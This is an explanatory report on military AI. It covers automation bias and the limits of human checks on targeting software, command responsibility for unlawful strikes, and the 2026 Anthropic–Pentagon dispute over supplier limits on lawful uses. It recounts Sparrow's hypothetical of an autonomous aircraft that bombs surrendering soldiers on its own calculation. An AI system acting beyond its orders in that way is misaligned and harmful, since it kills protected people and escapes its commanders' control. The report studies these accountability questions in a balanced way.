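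## Whether a human supervisor can catch the machine's errors

An operator with ten seconds to call off an attack must first notice that the weapon has made a mistake. People often fail to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguish two forms in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by letting an autonomous weapon dive on a bus.

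The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are. For example, a missile crew could kill people on its own side by ignoring a correct warning that the aircraft on its screen is friendly.

### How much error a check leaves

Suppose a machine proposes targets and a person approves or rejects each one. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that the person catches. The share of proposals that end in a wrongful attack is then:

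**remaining error = e × (1 − c)**

If 10 per cent of a machine's 1,000 proposals are wrong and the supervisor catches half of the errors, 50 wrong proposals (5 per cent of the total) still go ahead.

A person can have a high c without being good at spotting errors. An officer who tossed a coin over each proposal would also catch half of the errors, but would reject half of the real targets too. Of the 500 attacks that remained, 50 would be wrongful, the same proportion as without the officer. A useful check has to reject a larger share of bad proposals than of good ones.

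A program's error rate and the share of errors its users catch also affect each other. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a program's error rate from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but its users trust it more and catch only 25 per cent of its errors instead of 70 per cent. The rate of uncaught errors would still be 3 per cent.

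### What a supervisor needs

Extra time helps only if the person has something to check the proposal against. Suppose a program has wrongly labelled 100 vehicles as launchers, and its user sees only the pictures the program used. In 40 of them, a careful person can see that the vehicle is a lorry. In the other 60, a load of pipes under a tarpaulin looks exactly like a launch tube. However long the user looks, c, the share of errors caught, cannot rise above 0.4. If a second drone films from the side and its pictures reveal half of the remaining 60 errors, c can reach 0.7. If e, the program's error rate, is 10 per cent, the second drone can reduce the remaining error from 6 per cent to 3 per cent at best.

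A second source is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two programs that read the same outdated phone record will agree, and their agreement may make the user more confident without making the target any more likely to be the right one.

Supervisors also need training in the task and in the ways the machine tends to fail, and they need the freedom to reject targets. If an officer's superiors demand more targets and treat every refusal as a delay, the officer may approve a doubtful one without believing the machine. Similarly, when an organisation's procedures direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the organisation's decision rather than the operator's bias, so training the operator would not fix them.

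### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Captain Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the crew detected the aircraft. He had known about it for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide.

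The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), but the crew made errors in using them. One operator picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft still on the ground, and announced that the contact was an F-14. Another sailor then reported repeatedly, eventually yelling, that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, and the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

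Navy medical staff thought "scenario fulfillment" might explain the sailor's reports. Once people are convinced that an attack is under way, they may reject data that don't fit. Confusion over track numbers may also have been a cause. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, he heard that the contact was descending, which was true of the jet, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, examines this mix-up as a possible explanation for the altitude error, which the official investigation never satisfactorily resolved.

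The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the error mattered. General Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings.

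The official record contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues, who present the incident as harmful distrust of a machine and write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", a judgement it left to people. USS Sides, another American ship nearby, is a better example of misplaced trust. Its captain concluded that the contact was an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did.

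The Vincennes incident shows that requiring a human decision guarantees very little, even when the correct altitude is on a screen the human can check. It is not evidence about how autonomous weapons behave, because people chose the target and fired. Nor does it show that a machine would have spared the airliner, since a program told to attack any unidentified aircraft that kept closing on the ship and ignored warnings would also have fired.

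### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot air defence missile system can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In automatic mode it is roughly what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. They also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

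The same record looks excellent when measured against the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It calculated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to an accident.

The Board found several problems. One aircraft had been classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links to other air defence units were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", with few ways to check what its screen showed. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq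 friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The crews therefore lacked both the independent information and the practice to question the software. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

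The Patriot cases are much better evidence about autonomy than the Vincennes, because the Patriot system misclassified the targets and its operators did not stop it. But the Board's public summary doesn't specify which mode each battery was in, or whether the crew could have stopped the missile in time. The summary also doesn't support removing the automation, which had just defeated nine missiles. The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. It also wanted a working identification system, which would reduce the machine's errors instead of relying on tired crews to catch more of them.

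### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that supervision can fail but not how often it does. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

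In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still going through that process. They decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

The chance that people would change their answer after advice from the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more have learned its limits.

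That is plausible, but the experiment measured how often people switched, not how often switching made them wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. Only 25 people reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. People who were good at the task also switched less. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

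Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. This time they looked at errors in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

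Kahn and colleagues describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It suggests that officers may be less prone to the bias than critics fear, though it cannot show that West Point's training is the reason. The cadets volunteered, the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, and no lives depended on identifying the aircraft correctly. Both experiments also used an invented adviser that gave very short answers. Current AI often gives plausible but false answers, which may be harder to catch. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which matter most to someone who supervises an autonomous weapon and has to step in without being prompted.

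The results on distrust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so the figure, taken literally, means that people rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count probably includes many participants who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

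### Lavender

The best-known allegation of careless human review concerns Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. In this account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the targets and other people carried out the strikes.

Officers did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024). One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. The magazine put the system's error rate at 10 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that another source told the Guardian he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being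 a stamp of approval", and that others described constant pressure to produce more targets.

The army denied much of this in a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The statement gives no figures for how long analysts spend on each target or how often the database is wrong.

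If the sources are right, the check could have caught few of the machine's errors. Confirming that a target is male catches a mistake only when the machine has picked out a woman. If we suppose that one error in ten is of this kind, c is 0.1, and the check lowers an error rate of 10 per cent only to 9 per cent. If analysts did examine every target against separate intelligence, c could have been far higher. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army's directives describe what analysts must do, while the sources describe what they say happened.

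*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim about seconds per target "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the Washington Post, and think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required in a target. If so, the problem would remain but start with commanders, because a commander who accepts weaker evidence raises e for every analyst further down. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst working from the same data would struggle to notice these flaws.

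### Which remedies anyone has tested

The evidence for the proposed remedies varies a lot, and little of it comes from soldiers.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users how thoroughly the adviser has been tested | Randomised experiment by Kahn and colleagues | Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the young civilians hardly distinguished |
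| Military education, including training in AI | Comparison of cadets with civilians by Kahn and colleagues, not randomised | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| Prompting users to question the output and verify it independently | A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues | The most effective kind of design measure |
| Explaining the machine's output | The same review | Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust |
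| Clearer displays, confirmation of key reports, more operator control | Recommendations after the Vincennes and Patriot accidents | Proposals by investigators, not trials |

Cadets in the experiment gained nothing from relying on the testing label, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either label. Outside the laboratory, though, it makes sense to trust a well-tested system more.

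The finding about explanations is a problem for suppliers who promise that their software will show its reasoning. An explanation drawn from the machine's own evidence gives the user no new evidence to check the answer against. A second sensor, or an analyst who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer, would be a better check, but both take time and staff.

An army could measure c by mixing known false targets into its analysts' work during exercises and counting how many the analysts reject. It would also have to count the real targets they reject, because an analyst who rejected everything would score a perfect c.

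## Who answers for an unlawful attack

An analyst who approves a false target in war may cause unlawful deaths, and someone may have to answer for them. A court can try the person who carried out the attack or a superior who let it happen, and other governments can hold the state responsible. The law on superiors is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it assumes that a human subordinate committed a crime.

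### What command responsibility requires

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, even if the superiors did not order them. The main texts are Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977) and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Element | Protocol I, Article 86 | Rome Statute, Article 28 (military commanders) |
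|---|---|---|
| Relationship | A superior, whose subordinate committed a breach | A commander with effective control over forces that committed crimes |
| Knowledge | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Failure | Did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution |

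Suppose the pilots of a drone unit deliberately fly their drones into ambulances. Their colonel has effective control because she can transfer them, ground the drones or call the military police. A general in another region may outrank her but have no power over the unit. If a report of the strikes is on the colonel's desk but she hasn't read it, she still has the information the Protocol requires. If no report exists because she told her staff not to write any, the Protocol's wording is harder to apply, but a court could still find under the Rome Statute that she should have known.

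Article 28 makes civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, harder to convict than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The article also says the crimes must result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, but lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors have to prove that link.

Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. According to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, command responsibility is also customary law in both international and civil wars, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol. The ICRC adds that states must make a commander's failure to act punishable under their own law.

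### The Bemba appeal

The last element, failure to act, can be very hard to prove. Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion, and over the next few months they murdered, raped and pillaged. The ICC convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. On 8 June 2018 its appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

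The majority did not dispute that crimes had occurred, but held that the trial judges had not properly established that Bemba failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures". He had set up inquiries and written to the UN's representative in the country, but the trial judges thought these steps were inadequate and meant mainly to protect his army's image.

The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors in the trial judges' reasoning on this element. The judges had underestimated how hard it was for a "remote commander" to investigate in a foreign country and ignored his claim that he wrote to the country's prime minister about an investigation. They had also blamed him for the poor results of other people's inquiries and judged his efforts against a whole wave of crimes. The majority threw out many of the individual acts because prosecutors had added them too late,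 which left one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging.

Under the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), commanders need not try every conceivable measure. They may weigh the effect on military operations and choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to work. Judges must identify what a reasonably diligent commander would have done at the time, and may not simply list hypothetical measures afterwards.

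The two dissenting judges called the majority's analysis deeply flawed and noted that Bemba could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* also criticises the majority's explanations, and a contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the ruling erodes the doctrine's foundations. The majority was right to worry about hindsight, but its test gives a distant commander wide discretion. The colonel with the drone unit could suspend the pilots and keep the rest of her drones flying, and a prosecutor who thought this inadequate would have to identify what else she should have done. Later judges may depart from the ruling because the Rome Statute permits but does not require them to follow earlier decisions.

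National authorities can be lenient as well. Australia's Brereton Report found credible information that Australian soldiers had committed many war crimes, but said that no commander above patrol level should bear criminal responsibility. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Command Responsibility in the Brereton Report*, sees some basis for calling the report's standard for command responsibility compatible with international law, because accepted standards vary so widely, but argues that it weakens accountability.

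### A machine cannot be the subordinate

Commanders can be held responsible for a breach committed by "a subordinate" under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, and for crimes committed by their forces under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The ICC can try only natural persons, and it normally has to prove that they acted with intent and knowledge. An autonomous munition that hits a school bus is not a person and has no intent, so it has committed no crime that its commander could be held responsible for failing to prevent.

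The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The rule covers definitions of crimes rather than forms of liability, but any defence lawyer would rely on it if judges treated an autonomous weapon as a kind of soldier.

The officer who launches the munition can be liable directly, so prosecutors don't need the analogy. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who commits a crime, orders it or helps with it. For this purpose, the munition is a tool, like a rifle. Command responsibility, under Article 28, applies to the officer's superiors if they failed to stop or punish her. If she committed no crime, the ICC cannot convict her superiors under Article 28 either.

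The Protocol is broader, because it also covers breaches of humanitarian law that are not crimes and allows disciplinary as well as criminal penalties. An officer who forgets to check the no-strike list may have broken the rule on precautions without committing a war crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* likewise warns against confusing commanders' duties in war with the list of crimes that the ICC can try.

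### One strike in three versions

Suppose a captain sends four loitering munitions to search farmland for rocket launchers. One of them destroys a grain lorry and kills the driver.

In the first version, she wants to cut off a town's food and has loaded a profile that matches grain lorries. The software picked this particular lorry, but she directed the attack at civilians and civilian property, which is a war crime. A technician who prepared the profile in order to help her would be liable for assisting. If her colonel saw the profile and let the launch go ahead, he could be guilty under command responsibility.

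In the second version she is looking for launchers, but a bulletin has warned her that the seeker mistakes one covered lorry in ten for a launcher. She expects about three covered lorries on the road. If the seeker's mistakes are independent, there is a 27 per cent chance that it will mistake at least one of them for a launcher. Her headquarters wants results, so she launches and hopes that it won't.

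Most people would call this reckless, but recklessness is probably not enough for the ICC. The Rome Statute normally requires that a person either mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The captain knew only that a lorry might be hit. Suppose it is harvest week and she expects 30 covered lorries. The chance of at least one match rises to about 96 per cent, and a prosecutor could argue that she knew a lorry would be hit. Even then, it would be unclear which crime to charge. One candidate is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm, but lawyers could argue about whether harm to a lorry that the software selected as its target is "incidental".

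Other courts may be stricter. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. The captain's army could also discipline her and her colonel for neglecting precautions. Her own country would probably deal with the case, because the ICC leaves cases to states that are genuinely willing and able to investigate them, and rejects those that are not grave enough.

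In the third version, the army has tested the seeker well and troops have closed the road. The driver gets around the barrier, and frost on his load causes the seeker to err in a way that no test had revealed. The captain made a mistake of fact that rules out criminal intent, so she is not guilty, and neither is her colonel. But both now know about the fault, and if they launch the same munitions on the next frosty night without finding out what went wrong, their case becomes the same as the second version.

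The state might not owe the driver's family anything in the third version. A soldier's acts count as acts of the state, but the state is responsible only if those acts broke a rule, and an attacker who took every feasible precaution may not have broken one.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that with advanced enough machines nobody would deserve the blame, whatever the law said. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they are surrendering. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs like this:

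1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack wrong targets, and once it learns from experience it can make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the machine's choice but do not determine it.
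4. The machine is not responsible, because to be punished it would have to be able to suffer.
5. Nobody else could take the blame.
6. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but don't understand them well enough to deserve punishment, and whose commanders don't fully control them.

He defends the first premise as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". He also thinks relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that make this normal.

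The fourth premise is the safest, at least for existing machines. The second is also fairly strong, because a programmer who honestly describes a fault passes the decision on to someone else. But engineers who hide a fault are negligent, so Sparrow's argument doesn't excuse them. A badly organised army can also leave nobody who both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it, which is the failure the tracing condition describes. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter, attributes any such gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to the technology.

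Most of the dispute is about whether the commander is responsible. Armies argue that an officer accepts the risk when activating the weapon. Sparrow accepts this argument for existing weapons, as he does for artillery shells that land off target. He thinks it fails once a machine truly chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a decision the officer did not make.

But the officer did decide to launch. People who let a dangerous dog loose in a playground are to blame, even though the dog chose whom to bite. The less predictable the machine is, the more reckless it is to launch it, so unpredictability is a poor excuse. If the machine is very reliable, launching it may be reasonable, but then unlawful attacks should be rare, and Sparrow's first premise is consistent with rare cases in which nobody is to blame. He could answer that bombing the surrendering soldiers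 was the machine's decision, not an accident. This is the best part of his argument, and it depends on whether a machine can decide anything in that sense. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) argues that it can't, and concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us".

A law against reckless launches would make the commander's liability clearer. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might be used to assign liability. A general could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. That would give the army someone to dismiss, but jailing a general who had done nothing wrong would be the unfairness that worries Sparrow. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that people in this debate often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about what responsibility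 is. Sparrow assumes that responsibility requires control over the particular act, while an army may assign it along with a post.

The fifth premise leaves out the state. Under the Rome Statute, trying individuals does not affect a state's own responsibility, and according to the ICRC, international law traditionally treats violations as committed by states. A state can pay compensation and change its weapons. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. But a state can also keep its reasons for an attack secret, and Sparrow thinks relatives should hear them. The ICRC notes that the fact-finding commission provided for in Protocol I can investigate only if both parties accept its authority, and publishes its findings only with their consent.

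Sparrow's argument therefore doesn't show that anyone escapes blame for attacks with the munitions armies use today, and he doesn't claim it does. For those weapons, the more serious gap is in the second version of the captain example, where someone is plainly at fault but may have committed no crime the ICC can punish.

### Commanders who rely on software

Sparrow noticed that a similar problem arises when a person makes the final decision based on what a computer reports. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, asks who is responsible if the soldier who fires has neither the information nor the power to challenge a target chosen by AI. Responsibility may pass to someone higher in the chain of command, but it's hard to say who.

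The Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide is in this position. The software, which gives the target a confidence score of 0.94, belongs to an ally. The commander did not build it and cannot fully audit it. If the score is accurate, about six in every hundred targets with that score will be wrong. No rule sets how many is too many. The Cove's article reports that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for commanders who rely on such a recommendation. The Australian defence department's AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, respect for certain values and proportionate controls, but does not provide a procedure for applying these requirements when approving a strike. The general test of what a reasonable commander would do still applies.

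The article cites Articles 86 and 87 and wrongly applies command responsibility to a commander who approves a strike. That commander answers for the strike directly, while command responsibility applies to the commander's superiors.

Its practical proposals are better. It suggests five procedures that units could try out:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander repeats each before approving.
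- Staff flag targets when the data are doubtful or the model has recently changed.
- A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five fixed questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- After each strike the unit records the model, its confidence score, any flags and the checks that people made.

The last, a record made at the time, would help a court most. In each version of the captain's strike, the verdict depended on what she knew at launch, and such a record is much better evidence of that than her memory. It could also protect an officer who had been careful. The legal officer's questions look less practical, because in the article's scenario that officer has thirty seconds to give advice, or six seconds per question.

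## Whether suppliers and legislatures may add limits of their own

An officer who approves a target on a program's advice is also relying on the company that supplied the program, and that company may not want the army to use it for every attack that the law allows. Suppliers and legislators can only set limits from outside the chain of command. A company can write conditions into its contract or train its software to refuse certain tasks. A legislature can pass a law that commanders have no power to waive.

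### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude, a large language model made by the American AI company Anthropic, can analyse documents and, with the right tools, carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. A program like it could assign targets to drones without a person approving each one, which is a more plausible worry than Claude being built into a missile.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

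That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

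A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

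The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. NOTUS says Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's two limits did not rule out this kind of decision support as long as people approved the attacks, even if an officer had only a few seconds to check each target.

### Two rulings within a month

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

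| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which Congress passed after a 2010 debate on cyberattacks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
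| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic deserve a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |

Michael had written in March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger.

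Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks already "manipulates" its design, so the appeals court didn't need to find that Anthropic could interfere later. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive but said the 2018 statute doesn't require one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces lawful terms it dislikes.

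The National Law Review adds that even a supplier able to cut off software for non-payment might now qualify. This worry is fair because every developer decides some things its software will not do. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted those findings here without requiring a review of each system that used Claude.

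Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to impose terms on the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. The courts disagreed about what else the department may do to a vendor that refuses its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling extends a law about hostile foreigners to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured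 the executive.

### What other suppliers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Under his January policy, new AI contracts must allow any lawful use. American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the Directive permits them after review, so a supplier that signs without adding restrictions accepts that its software may be used in one. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's policies, which it can rewrite.

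OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. It had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was not a neutral judge, because his company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. A technical safeguard can stop a use that a contract only prohibits. But a safeguard that prevents the model from doing certain tasks resembles what the appeals court called manipulation more than a contract clause does.

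### The clause on suppliers in NSPM-11

President Trump's June memorandum went further. It requires agencies to use contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system used for national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

The clause is mainly about technical power. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and it can change how a model behaves if it can send updates. Taking those powers away is sensible even if the supplier means well, because an update the department hasn't tested could suddenly make a targeting program worse.

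On the facts Lin found, Anthropic had no such power over the models it had delivered. It is less clear whether the clause also covers a model trained to refuse certain tasks, since such a model might "prevent use" without further action by its maker.

Another part of the memorandum matters more for suppliers that rely on contract conditions. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises government contractors, takes this to include AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

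### The argument for government and command

Voters can remove the civilian leaders who command soldiers, but not the executives of a technology company. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use of force therefore shares in deciding how to fight without answering to the public or bearing responsibility for the attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The operator and commanders have a strong claim to make these decisions because they must answer for them.

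A supplier's limit could also get troops killed. Suppose several hundred drones are approaching a base, and the crew want to switch their defences to a mode in which software picks the targets. If the licence forbids fully autonomous weapons, somebody has to work out whether this mode counts as one, and even the Directive's definitions overlap. A crew under attack should not have to ask a supplier for permission, but Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time for an exception.

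The problem also affects the wider defence industry, because arms makers use general-purpose software too. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael objected that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, and asked who is in his department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when an essential supplier takes the business but reserves control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

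### The argument for the supplier

A supplier has seen its product fail in ways that the customer may not have. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and were not meant to question the military's expertise in running operations. Similarly, an engine manufacturer can warn against flying above a certain altitude without claiming authority over air force operations. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If that is right, the limit protects troops as well as civilians, because the software could mistakenly target friendly forces.

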